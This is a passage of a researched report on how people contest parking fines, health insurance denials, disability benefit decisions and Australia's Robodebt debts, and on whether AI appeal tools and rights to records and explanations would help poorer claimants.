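But the calculation depends on how much pay the driver loses by contesting. A driver who writes the letter in the evening loses none and should nearly always contest. A graduate earning $44 an hour who gives up two hours of paid work loses $88 and should pay the $60 fine instead. Many well-off drivers may do this with small fines, which would make fines different from property tax, where richer owners file appeals far more often. Hearings still favour people with paid leave.

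### Who ignores the letters in New York

Whether drivers who do nothing would use a free tool depends on why they do nothing. The best evidence comes from New York City, which in June 2012 began sending its first reminder about 20 days after a parking ticket, instead of after the first late penalty at 30 days. In *Reminders Work, but for Whom?*, Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2022) used this change to see which drivers responded, counting either a payment or a contest as a response.

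*Reminders Work, But for Whom?* used drivers' records to estimate three types: about a third responded readily, about 40% were in between and a quarter rarely responded. Its *Online Appendices* (2021) give results for people who had not responded by about day 20. Among the readiest drivers, sending the reminder letter earlier raised the share who responded over the next 19 days or so from 73% to 88%. Among those who rarely responded, it raised the share from 9.7% to 10.7%. After ten weeks, only about a third of this last group's tickets had drawn any response.

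The researchers matched drivers' addresses to census data. When a neighbourhood's median household income was twice as high, the estimated chance that a driver was a low responder was about 5 percentage points lower. That difference shrank to about 2 points after adjusting for education, race, language and commuting. The difference by race was larger, as the estimated chance was about 16 points higher in an entirely Black neighbourhood than in an entirely white one, even after these adjustments. As in Chicago, these figures describe neighbourhoods, not individual drivers.

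The city randomly added information to some versions of the first letter and forceful language to others, but all versions got nearly the same response. The low responders did react strongly to traditional incentives, according to the paper's abstract. Without such incentives, reminders mainly benefited people who were already fairly prompt. Smith School of Business' *When a nudge can hurt the disadvantaged* reports that 87% of the late-fee savings went to timely responders.

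Some people may not contest a fine because they never open the notice. ideas42's *Helping New York City Drivers Avoid Unnecessary Debt* (2022) describes drivers who avoid mail about their tickets, and an envelope that the city redesigned in a less blaming tone to get them to open it. It reports that the city can clamp or tow a car once ticket debt reaches $350, and that getting the car back often costs more than $700. ideas42's *How behaviorally designed notices increase timely responses* reports that clearer court notices and envelopes in California raised timely responses to traffic citations by 7%. They also led to a 140% increase in use of an online system that reduces fines according to ability to pay. People may respond more when the notice offers an option they can afford.

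### What happened when contesting paid

New York also ran something close to a test of cheaper contests. Until February 2012, the city automatically offered any driver who contested a ticket $10 to $25 off to drop the contest. It ended the scheme because it believed drivers were gaming it. Based on the totals in the appendices, drivers contested about 34% of tickets while the discount lasted and about 19% in the months after it ended.

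The share of tickets with no response after 135 days barely changed, from about 9% with the discount to 11% without it. So nearly all of the extra contests came from people who would otherwise have paid rather than ignored the ticket. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have played some part. It also covers both correct and wrong tickets, and a driver who took the discount on a wrong ticket still paid most of a fine they did not owe.

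If free drafting works like the discount, it will mostly prompt contests from drivers who would otherwise have paid. That would help those drivers by correcting more errors. But people who pay on time probably have more money on average than those who don't, judging by the late fees in Chicago, so the gap in corrections could widen. No study yet settles this. The research in Chicago and New York does not compare how often richer and poorer drivers contest wrong fines, or how often they win.

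### What a drafting tool removes, and what it leaves

Pine AI now advertises an AI agent that reads a Chicago ticket, identifies possible defences, writes the letter and files it, much as DoNotPay offered to do for parking tickets a decade ago. If it works as advertised, it removes most of the two hours in the table and the need to know which defences the city accepts. A tool with access to the city's street-cleaning schedules could also run the same check as Henricks and colleagues and show a driver within seconds that a ticket was wrong. Many drivers who pay such tickets probably never find out they were wrong.

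The evidence that such tools work on fines is still thin, consisting mostly of sellers' claims and individual stories, like that of the driver who beat a parking ticket with ChatGPT after three years. Tools can also mislead people about the rules. One Pine AI page lists the time to dispute a Chicago ticket as 21 days, after which the right to dispute ends, while another lists it as usually seven. The city allows 21 days from its notice and then an in-person petition. A driver who read the second page on day ten might give up while there was still time to dispute the ticket.

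An AI tool doesn't extend the deadline, and it can't help until the driver opens the notice and thinks of using it. It also doesn't cover the day off for a hearing, the $367 court fee or the fine if the driver loses. Even a good letter may not be enough. Chicago's hearings accept the ticket itself as evidence, according to Henricks and colleagues, so the driver has to disprove it. Wills lost despite having photographs and a clear argument.

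Many drivers who struggle with fines also have no grounds to contest them. Rodney Perry, a 28-year-old Chicago entrepreneur, got 11 camera tickets in 2021 and told ProPublica that he accepted responsibility for them. Penalties raised his debt above $700, he couldn't work out how to join a payment plan online, and the city clamped his car. He borrowed from his sister to get it back. An AI tool might have helped him join the payment plan, but he would still have needed the money. Sutton and Tilahun recommended that Chicago cap late fees, stop doubling unpaid fines and scale fines to ability to pay, which would help drivers who struggle to pay, whether or not their tickets were correct.

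## Appealing insurance denials and benefit decisions

When a US health insurer refuses to pay for care, the doctor or hospital may lose money too, and its billing staff may contest the refusal before the patient does anything. A wrong parking ticket usually gives only the driver a reason to fight it. Insurance denials also involve larger sums. In a 2025 survey by the Commonwealth Fund, a US health research foundation, more than half of the people asked about denied claims said the original bill was $1,000 or more (*How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*).

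Insurers can refuse coverage before treatment by denying prior authorization, or afterwards by denying the claim. The patient or the doctor can ask the insurer to reconsider, and for some kinds of denial an independent reviewer can then overrule the insurer. Insurers increasingly use software to review requests and claims, and class actions accuse national insurers of using algorithms to wrongly deny claims. The published rates don't separate denials by software from denials by staff, so the figures below cover both.

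### How often patients appeal, and how often they win

The best US figures come from KFF, a health policy research organisation that compiles insurers' reports. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers private insurance sold on the Affordable Care Act Marketplace in states that use the federal site HealthCare.gov. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers prior authorization in Medicare Advantage plans. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the first figures from a new federal reporting rule.

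| Type of denial | Year | Denials appealed | Appeals that reversed the denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace claims | 2024 | Under 1% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization | 2025 | Not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care prior authorization | 2025 | Not reported | 47% |
| Marketplace prior authorization | 2025 | Not reported | 43% |

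In 2024, Marketplace insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or 19% of those claims. Patients appealed about 263,000 of the denials, roughly 3 in 1,000. Of the patients who lost, only about 4% went on to an independent reviewer. In a 2023 KFF survey, 34% of Marketplace members knew they had the right to an independent review, compared with 58% of people on Medicare.

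Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024. The share appealed has risen from 7.5% in 2019, but doctors and patients still left more than 3.6 million denials unchallenged.

Much of the fall in the Medicare Advantage overturn rate, from 80.7% in 2024 to 67% in 2025, probably comes from differences in how the two figures were calculated. The 2024 figure pools every appeal, while the 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers and weights each insurer by its membership. An insurer with many members and few appeals therefore counts for more than it would in a pooled rate. The new rule also lets insurers publish percentages without the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate a take-up rate for 2025.

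Medicaid patients, who have low incomes, win appeals less often than Medicare Advantage patients. One possible reason is that when a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which gives the insurer a reason to look carefully the first time. Medicaid and Marketplace patients have to ask for an outside review themselves. An AI appeal tool could help them do that after they lose the first appeal, but an automatic referral reaches everyone, including people who would never look for a tool.

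### Why half of patients say they appealed

The Commonwealth Fund analysed answers from 4,589 privately insured adults aged 19 to 64. In the past year, 21% of them or a family member had been denied care that a doctor recommended, and about half of this group had challenged the denial. Both this figure and an appeal rate under 1% can be right, though they seem to conflict.

The insurers' appeal rates are based on claims, while the survey's are based on people. An insurer might deny 20 of a family's claims, 19 for small items such as blood tests and one for a $2,000 scan. If the family appeals only the scan denial, the insurer records an appeal rate of 5%.

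Small denials like these are common. *Fragmented Insurance and Billing Frictions* (League, Shepard and Wagner, 2026) used insurance records covering nearly all private insurers in Massachusetts and found that denials were more frequent for cheap, routine services than for expensive ones. About 28% of denied items were for procedures that the insurer turned down more than 80% of the time. Patients may never hear about some of these denials, or may owe nothing because the doctor absorbs the loss.

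The survey also covered more than formal appeals. People who "challenged" a denial may have phoned the insurer or asked the doctor to resubmit the bill. John, a focus group participant whose insurer refused physical therapy after shoulder surgery, planned to have his therapist reword the request and resubmit it. Insurers count formal appeals, and KFF's count of denials excludes claims that insurers pay after a doctor resubmits them. In KFF's 2023 survey, only one in ten insured adults who had had a problem with their insurance said they had filed a formal appeal, though many of those problems were probably not denials.

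So the figure of under 1% is a poor guide to how many people give up on a denial that matters to them. A company selling an AI appeal tool could use it to suggest that 99% of patients need the product. The survey suggests the true share is nearer half, although people may be more likely to remember the denials they fought than the ones they let go.

People who did not challenge a denial often thought it would make no difference, doubted that they had a right to appeal or did not know whom to contact. A tool could quickly explain their right to appeal and whom to contact, but the belief that a challenge would make no difference is partly accurate. Among people who challenged a claim denial, 33% said the insurer reduced or cancelled what they owed, and 36% said it turned them down. Among people who challenged a prior authorization denial, 30% got the recommended care approved and a quarter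 got approval for something else.

Waiting also discourages people from appealing. More than 60% of people who had received a decision on a denied claim had waited at least a month for it. Some focus group participants said their doctor or hospital had threatened to send the unpaid bill to debt collectors in the meantime. Oscar, a man in his thirties whose insurer refused to cover lab tests, paid because he was busy and worried about his credit record. An AI tool might have saved him time, but the bill would still have been due while the insurer decided.

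### Denials that nobody appeals

The share of all denials that are wrong is much lower than the 80.7% overturn rate on appeal. At the 2024 rates, doctors and patients appeal 115 of every 1,000 prior authorization denials and win 93. If the other 885 were wrong just as often, insurers would have wrongly refused 807 requests in total. But the health department's inspector general, whose experts checked a random sample, found that 13% of denied requests met the coverage rules, which would be 130 out of 1,000.

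The two figures differ partly because people choose which denials to appeal. A doctor who has seen an insurer reverse a denial for the same scan will appeal again, but won't appeal a hopeless case. Appeals can also add evidence. If the first request lacked a test result and the appeal includes it, the insurer may have been right both to refuse at first and to approve later. The 13% figure is therefore not an upper limit on successful appeals, since some of the other 87% might succeed with better documents. But if an AI tool led more people to appeal, the new appellants would probably win less often than current ones, so a fall in the overturn rate after a tool's launch would not by itself mean that the tool wrote bad appeals.

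Appeal success rates also differ widely between insurers. In 2024, Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded 95.5% of the time at Centene and 51.0% at Kaiser. In the Marketplace in 2025, Centene reversed 54% of the prior authorization denials that patients or doctors appealed, while Health Care Service Corporation reversed 16%. To correct a patient who underestimates the odds, a tool would need the rate for the patient's own insurer rather than an average. Ideally, it would also have that insurer's rate for the type of treatment, but insurers don't have to publish this.

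### Income and denials

Poorer patients start with more denials to contest. In *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care*, Hoagland, Yu and Horný (2024) examined 10.3 million claims for services such as cancer screening, contraception and wellness visits, which 1.5 million privately insured patients received between 2017 and 2020. The Affordable Care Act generally makes this care free to patients, so denying it is more suspicious than denying other care. Insurers denied 2.11% of the care for patients with household incomes under $30,000 and 1.02% for those with incomes of $100,000 or more.

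The gap shrank when the researchers compared patients with the same type of service, area and insurer, but the poorest group's odds of a denial were still 43% higher. Patients with less education also had more denials, but that difference disappeared after the same adjustment. The exact size of the income gap is uncertain because the income data came from sources such as purchase records and voter registration, and were missing for 28% of visits. The direction is clearer, because the odds of a denial rose at each step down the income scale.

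Poorer patients are also less likely to appeal. In Miranda Yaver's survey behind *Rationing by Inconvenience*, 36% of the 1,340 adults had experienced a denial. Yaver reports in the Scholars Strategy Network's *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It* that, among them, each $25,000 drop in household income went with a fall of 3 percentage points in the chance of appealing. At that rate, a patient on $25,000 would be 9 points less likely to appeal than one on $100,000. The estimate depends on what roughly 480 people remembered. The gap is far smaller than the 41-point one in Dallas County property tax appeals, although that comparison reaches much further up the wealth scale.

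Michal Horný, a health policy researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and colleagues reviewed 51,299 denied claims from 2017 to 2019, all for preventive care or services that patients can shop around for. According to UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials*, patients with household incomes under $50,000, and the doctors who treated them, were less likely to contest a denial and less likely to succeed. Health Exec's *Patients making under $50K are less likely to have claim denials reversed* gives the success rates as 48% for this group and 52% for households with incomes over $100,000, with an average saving of $136 per reversal.

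The 48% and 52% success rates must be shares of contested denials, not of all denials as some press accounts present them, because only about 25% of denials were contested, according to OR Manager's *Low-income patients face uphill battle overturning insurance claim denials, study shows* (2025). If both groups had contested 25% of their denials, 12% of poorer patients' denials and 13% of richer patients' denials would have been reversed. The difference in who contests adds to this gap.

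Accounts also conflict on race. Health Exec reported that Black and Hispanic patients were less likely to win, but it quotes the paper as finding racial minority patients "more likely than non-Hispanic white patients to have cost-sharing obligations reduced". UMass Amherst's account matches the paper. Minority patients contested fewer denials, won a larger share of those they contested and saved less per win. The researchers think that some may have contested only the most obvious errors, which would raise their success rate, or may have faced barriers to contesting at all. By contrast, *Rationing by Inconvenience* found that Black patients on Medicaid won less often. Both results may hold, since the claims study covered only private insurance.

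The findings on education also seem to conflict, but the studies measured different things. Horný's team found no link between education and contesting a denied claim. Duffy, Frasco and Trish (2024), in *Disparate Patient Advocacy When Facing Unaffordable and Problematic Medical Bills*, surveyed people who had received a bill that they disagreed with or could not afford. Of these, 61% had contacted the billing office, and people with less education or lower financial literacy were less likely to do so. Most of those who made contact reported financial relief, a correction or a better understanding of the bill. The survey covered only what patients did themselves, while the claims data also include what billing staff did for them, and a patient's education should matter less when staff do the work.

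Together, the studies suggest that appeals can close only part of the gap. At the rates above, insurers would deny 211 of 10,000 preventive claims from the poorest patients and 102 of 10,000 from the richest. If each group contested a quarter of its denials, with success rates of 48% and 52%, about 186 denials would remain among the poorer patients and 89 among the richer ones. Even if an AI tool got poorer patients to contest every denial and they still won 48% of the time, 110 would remain. This is a rough calculation, because it mixes two studies with different services and income groups, and some of the denials are correct. But it shows that poorer patients could appeal more often than richer ones and still have more claims left unpaid.

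### When the billing office does the appealing

Horný's team could not see who had contested each denial. They first assumed it was the patient, then realised that doctors and hospitals had a strong reason to do it, since collecting from one insurer is easier than chasing many patients for small sums. But Hoagland and colleagues found that doctors resubmitted only 32.4% of denied preventive claims. Contesting denials takes staff, and Horný told NEPM, a Massachusetts public broadcaster, that poorer patients may go to practices where one overwhelmed person does all the billing (*Low income patients more likely to have health claims denied research finds*, 2025).

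The best test of this idea compares safety-net providers, which treat many low-income patients, with other providers. Weinreb and Landon (2026), in *Variation in medical claim denials*, followed 234 million claims from 2019, worth $34.2 billion at Medicare prices. They classed doctors as safety-net providers if the share of their Medicare patients who were also on Medicaid was in the top fifth, and used a similar measure for hospitals. They counted any further submission of a denied claim as an appeal, a much broader definition than the one behind KFF's Marketplace figures.

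| Service | Provider | Denied at first | Denials later paid | Denied in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' services | Safety-net | 13.6% | 46.2% | 7.3% |
| Doctors' services | Other | 9.2% | 51.3% | 4.5% |
| Hospital stays | Safety-net | 18.3% | 64.0% | 6.6% |
| Hospital stays | Other | 14.7% | 70.7% | 4.3% |
| Hospital outpatient care | Safety-net | 13.3% | 57.8% | 5.6% |
| Hospital outpatient care | Other | 12.9% | 50.9% | 6.3% |

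The percentages are shares of the money billed, at Medicare prices. For doctors' services and hospital stays, safety-net providers initially lost more to denials and then recovered less. For outpatient care they recovered more and ended up slightly ahead, which understaffed billing offices alone would not easily explain.

Most of the gap in final denial rates between safety-net doctors and other doctors arises before anyone appeals. Safety-net doctors had a final denial rate of 7.3%, compared with 4.5% for other doctors. If they had recovered the same share of denied money as other doctors, their rate would have been 6.6%, so better appeals would have closed only about a quarter of the gap.

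Weinreb and Landon offer several explanations for safety-net providers' higher denial rates. These providers may have too few billing staff, or too little bargaining power to win good contract terms from insurers. Their patients' coverage may change more often. The providers may also deliver more care that insurers are right to refuse. The researchers could not see the reasons for the denials, so they could not tell which explanations were correct. Adjusting for the mix of insurers narrowed the gap somewhat for doctors' services and hardly changed it for hospitals.

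League and colleagues provide some support for the first and third explanations. Providers that sent an insurer more claims had a smaller share of them denied, presumably because they had learned its rules. When patients changed insurer, their denial rate rose by about 5 percentage points, often because the doctor had billed the old one. Billing the right insurer fixes that error, and a well-written appeal letter from the patient adds nothing.

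How much of the cost of denials falls on patients is less clear. League and colleagues think most of the evidence suggests that providers bear it. Hoagland and colleagues found that 93% of denied preventive claims had an unpaid portion, with a median of $385. They presumed that patients were left with it, but acknowledged that doctors may write some of it off. Neither study could settle the question, because claims records include what insurers paid but not what patients paid. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, 43% of adults with a denied claim said it had caused medical debt that they were still paying off. The survey covers only denials that people noticed and remembered, which are probably worse than average.

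It matters whether patients or providers use an AI appeal tool. A tool for patients could help people whose doctors have given up on a claim. A billing office could use the same software to contest hundreds of denials at once, including those of patients who never open the insurer's letter. Weinreb and Landon cite research that found appealing cost providers about half the revenue at stake, so lowering that cost could make many more appeals worthwhile. If large hospitals adopt the software first, their mostly better-off patients would benefit first. Giving it to safety-net clinics could narrow the gap without requiring poorer patients to learn how to appeal.

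### Disability benefits, stage by stage

Claimants who appeal a benefit decision usually have no billing office to help them. Most published rates concern decisions made by officials rather than software, but they show how many people get through each stage of an appeal.

When the US Social Security Administration refuses an application for disability benefits, the applicant can ask for a reconsideration and then a hearing before a judge. In the early 2020s the agency approved just under 40% of initial applications. Roughly half of the people it refused asked for a reconsideration, which succeeded only about 15% of the time. Judges approved about half of the cases that reached a hearing, so an applicant who takes the second refusal as final misses the stage with the best odds. Applicants can usually hire a representative who takes a share of the back payments if they win, so up-front fees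 are a smaller obstacle than the wait, which often lasts more than a year.

Appeals over the UK's Personal Independence Payment, which helps with the extra costs of disability, follow a similar pattern. Claimants must ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider a decision before they can appeal to an independent tribunal. Claimants appealed about 8% of the decisions that followed an assessment between 2018 and the early 2020s, and tribunals overturned about 4% of all those decisions. Claimants won around 70% of the cases that reached a hearing. The 8% is a share of all decisions, including awards that claimants were happy with, so the appeal rate among dissatisfied claimants was higher. As with insurance, claimants who reach a hearing probably have stronger cases than those who stop earlier.

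### How Robodebt was undone

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software made the same mistake about hundreds of thousands of people. From 2016 Centrelink, the country's welfare agency, automatically compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed and the person did not supply payslips or similar proof, the system assumed they had earned the annual income in equal amounts over the year's 26 fortnights.

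Averaging annual income across fortnights gives wrong results for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the rest, correctly reporting no earnings. The annual total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would count A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight on benefits and issue a demand for repayment. People with casual or seasonal work, who tend to be poorer, were the most exposed to this error.

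Centrelink then left it to the person to disprove the debt, often with payslips from several years earlier. Most people paid at least something instead. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered A$751 million from about 381,000 of them (88%). Not all of these payments were voluntary, since the government could deduct money from benefits and used debt collectors.

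Relatively few people took their debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the independent body that reviewed Centrelink's decisions. Some won on grounds that applied to everyone. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed his decisions nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not read or rely on them.

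Court challenges ended the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, backed two women who challenged their debts in the Federal Court. The government wiped the first woman's debt before a judge could rule on it. In the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, it conceded in November 2019 that the debt was invalid and stopped raising debts from averages alone. In May 2020 it promised to refund 470,000 debts worth A$721 million. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

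An AI appeal tool could have helped individuals by spotting the averaging, explaining why it was wrong and working out fortnightly earnings from bank statements. If many more people had appealed, the government might also have found it harder to ignore the tribunal. But each successful appeal would have cancelled only one debt. The refunds reached people who had never contested a debt, including those who had thrown the letters away, so they helped the least confident claimants far more than better appeal letters could have.

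### What claimants think of a right to appeal

Governments often respond to worries about automated benefit decisions by promising that people can appeal to a human, but this does not seem to reassure claimants much. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK. Participants chose between waiting longer, such as eight weeks, for a human official and getting a faster decision from an AI system that was 5 to 30% more likely to refuse people wrongly. Many would accept slightly less accuracy for a quicker answer, but people on benefits were significantly more reluctant than others to let AI decide.

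About half of the participants in the UK survey received Universal Credit, the main benefit for households on low incomes. The researchers told some participants that, hypothetically, they could appeal the AI's decisions to human administrators. This raised trust slightly but did little to change participants' views on using AI.

The survey measured opinions about an imagined system, so it can't show how many claimants would appeal. Still, a right to appeal does little for people who don't expect to use it or don't expect to win, and many patients in the Commonwealth Fund survey who were denied coverage felt that way. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much claimants trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Officials who have never claimed a benefit may make the same mistake when they decide how much protection an appeal procedure provides.

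## Obtaining the reasons and the records

A right to appeal is also hard to use without knowing what the decision was based on. For instance, a driver fined by one of England's lagging speed cameras had no record of when the electronic sign had changed.

Someone contesting an automated decision generally needs to know the reason for it, the data the system used, the rule or score it applied and the deadline for appealing. Australian administrative law covers most of this for government decisions. Lyons and colleagues explain that people receive notice of a decision and instructions for starting a review, and can then ask for a statement of the facts the agency found, the evidence behind them and its reasons. They doubt that opaque software could easily produce such a statement, but point out that people may not need to know how a system works internally to contest its result.

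### What the law entitles people to in December 2026

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people demand a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. The organisation has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex. If a decision with serious effects was fully automated, the person can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, have a human review the case and contest the decision.

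In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on how much explanation people can expect. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of a computerised credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result may help. If a firm claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides what the customer may see.

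An explanation like this can expose an error. If the firm says a customer would have passed if not for an unpaid bill, a customer with no unpaid bills knows what to dispute. But this customer had to win one case to establish that the firm had broken the law and then go back to court to enforce the ruling, which few people would do over €10 a month.

The right to contest covers only decisions that a computer makes alone. The court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily, but an agency can still argue that its staff decide. The UK has similar rules, and HMRC says it used no automated decision-making on Child Benefit. If so, parents could not use this right, but they could still demand a copy of their data.

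These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026), would have made automated decisions easier to justify and let organisations refuse, delay or charge for access requests they consider abusive. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states' compromise text dropped the change to automated decisions. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing rules apply for now.

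The EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation, but it will probably be of little use before December 2027. Under *Article 86*, a person can ask whoever used a "high-risk" AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but a law amending the Act, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules that define most high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2030. The right may therefore never apply to some older private systems.

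It also covers only certain uses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists employment, education, law enforcement, migration, essential services and the courts among them. In private health insurance, the Act covers pricing and risk assessment but not refusals to pay claims.

The United States has no general right to an explanation of an automated decision, but some industries have their own rules. A lender that turns someone down must give the main reasons, usually within 30 days of the application. If a lender, insurer, employer or landlord relied on a credit or background report, it must name the company that supplied the report. The person then has 60 days to get a free copy and can dispute any errors in it. These adverse-action notices are useful when the data are wrong, but they do not reveal the lender's formula, and the lender does not have to reconsider.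 They don't cover parking fines or home values.

Most Americans whose insurer refuses to pay for care have a right to their claim file, the information the insurer used to decide. ProPublica's *Claim File Helper*, a free tool that writes the request letter, explains that the file can include case notes, internal messages and recordings of phone calls. Some patients had denials reversed after recordings showed that company staff had made errors in their cases. But few insurers tell patients how to request the file, and most people don't know they can.

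| Right | Reason | Data used | Rule or score | Appeal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, if a computer alone decided | Yes | In general terms | No |
| EU AI Act | Main elements | Not necessarily | Only the AI system's role | No |
| US adverse-action notice | Main reasons | Credit report, on request | Credit score, but not the formula | No right to appeal |
| US claim file | Yes | Yes | Often, if the insurer relied on a guideline | On the denial letter, not in the file |

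None of these rights stops the clock on an appeal while the person waits for an answer.

### How long the records take

The best official figures on delay cover the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. Agencies have 20 working days to answer, or 30 in unusual circumstances. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) counts 1,707,197 requests in the year to September 2025, 13.7% more than the year before. The number of requests still open past the legal deadline rose 27% to 339,671.

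Requests that agencies classed as simple took 49 days on average, up from 44. But 58 agencies averaged 20 days or less, including the Department of Homeland Security, which receives 60% of all requests. Slow agencies with few requests pull the average up, so it is a poor guide to the typical wait.

Response times for complex requests, which involve a lot of material or a search in several places, vary much more. Agencies answered 57% of them within 40 days and 75% within 100 days, down from 63% and 81% a year earlier. Almost 10% took more than 200 days. Such long waits explain why Reason's *The Freedom of Information Act Is Failing Due to Government Bloat* (2025) reported an average of 267 days for complex requests in earlier data, although most people wait far less.

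Agencies do not always release the records when they answer a request. They released everything in fewer than 10% of the requests they closed, released part in 38%, and found no records in 30%. People can appeal a refusal, which adds 94 days on average.

More requests and fewer staff both lengthened the queue. *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from OGIS, the federal office that mediates disputes over requests, found that full-time FOIA staff fell by 16% at 25 large agencies. The Department of Education lost 54% of its FOIA staff, according to a subcommittee report to the FOIA Advisory Committee (2026), which advises the government on FOIA. Government-wide, agencies closed 9% more requests with 14% fewer staff. If they had kept the previous year's staff and worked at the same pace, they would have closed about 1.9 million requests, more than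 they received. This estimate is rough because Homeland Security accounts for most of the increase and its requests may be quicker to process.

The figures for private insurers are less systematic. ProPublica reported that claim files are due within 30 days, but many people it interviewed waited one to three months and some never got theirs. Insurers also sometimes treated the request as an appeal, wrongly asked for a subpoena or sent an incomplete file.

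### Who asks for records

Margaret Kwoka, a US law professor, has used federal agencies' logs to study who requests their records. *FOIA, Inc.* (2016) showed that businesses made most of the requests at several agencies, and that some firms collected records in bulk to resell them. *First-Person FOIA* (2018) dealt with people who ask for their own files, often for an immigration case or a benefit claim. People facing deportation usually have no other way to see the government's file on them.

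The official figures don't separate these groups. But Homeland Security, which holds the immigration files, accounted for more than half of the increase in requests in 2025. Much of that growth probably came from immigrants and their lawyers during a year of heavier enforcement, whether or not they used AI.

Some requesters have no personal decision to contest. Massoglia's *People are requesting more government records than ever* (2026) attributes part of the growth in requests to advocacy groups, corporations and easier technology. Columbia Journalism Review's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026) describes how automated bulk requests, funded by right-wing money, have helped overwhelm FOIA offices. If these requests wait in the same queue as people's requests for their own files, the delay most harms those with a deadline.

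In Europe, people have also used access requests to contest decisions at work. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Uber drivers used GDPR requests to defend their rights as workers. It also describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded that the Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken employees' data rights.

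### When the records arrive too late

Suppose a US federal agency refuses someone a benefit and gives them 60 days from the letter's date to appeal. The letter arrives on day 5. With an AI tool, the person requests their file the next day, whereas without help they take a week to find out that they can. The table assumes that agencies count working days, as the legal limit does, so 49 days is about ten weeks.

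| Event | Without an AI tool | With an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Letter arrives | Day 5 | Day 5 |
| Person sends the request | Day 12 | Day 6 |
| Records arrive from an agency that takes 20 days | Day 40 | Day 34 |
| Appeal deadline | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Records arrive from an agency that takes 49 days | Day 81 | Day 75 |

The tool saves six days, which gives the person more time to write the appeal if the agency is quick. If the agency takes the average time, the records come at least two weeks too late with or without the tool. On the same assumption, more than 40% of complex requests would miss the deadline even if the person sent them on the day the agency wrote the letter.

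Other deadlines leave more or less time to obtain records. Patients with private US insurance usually have 180 days to appeal, so a claim file that takes three months still arrives in time if they request it in the first few weeks. In the Child Benefit cases, parents had one month to reply to HMRC. A doctor's surgery also has a month to answer a request for a child's medical records, or up to three if the request is complex. Even a parent who asked on the first day could receive the records on the day the reply was due.

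When records may not arrive before the deadline, the usual solution is to file a short appeal on time and add the evidence later. Many procedures allow this, and it is one of the most useful things an AI tool could tell someone. Some agencies also let people see their file as part of the appeal. Social Security does this for disability claims, so claimants avoid the FOIA queue. But an early appeal may fail if a reviewer decides it without a hearing before the records arrive, which is why patient advocates recommend getting the claim file first.

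### Who can wait, pay or sue

Waiting for the file does more harm if the decision has already taken effect, as it had for parents whose Child Benefit HMRC had stopped. A patient with savings can pay for a refused scan and argue about the bill afterwards, but a patient without savings has to wait for both the file and the scan.

FOIA requesters cannot pay for faster processing. Agencies collected only $2.5 million in fees in 2025, or 0.38% of what the system cost them. They give priority to urgent requests, but only if the requester shows a compelling need, such as a threat to someone's life, and a benefit dispute rarely qualifies. A requester with money can still hire a lawyer who knows which office holds the file and how to ask for it narrowly, which may keep the request out of the slow queue.

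Once an agency misses the legal deadline, the requester can sue. NOTUS, a US news site, describes this as the only option left after appeals have just added delay. Filing in federal court costs $405, and judges can waive the fee for people who can't afford it, but few people could manage the case without a lawyer. ProPublica reports that some people have also sued their health plan for failing to produce a claim file on time.

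A lawsuit can also help people who could never bring one themselves. In 2020, after immigrants and lawyers brought a class action, a federal judge in California ordered the immigration agencies to clear their backlog of requests for immigration files within 60 days and to meet the legal deadline from then on.

### Requests written by AI

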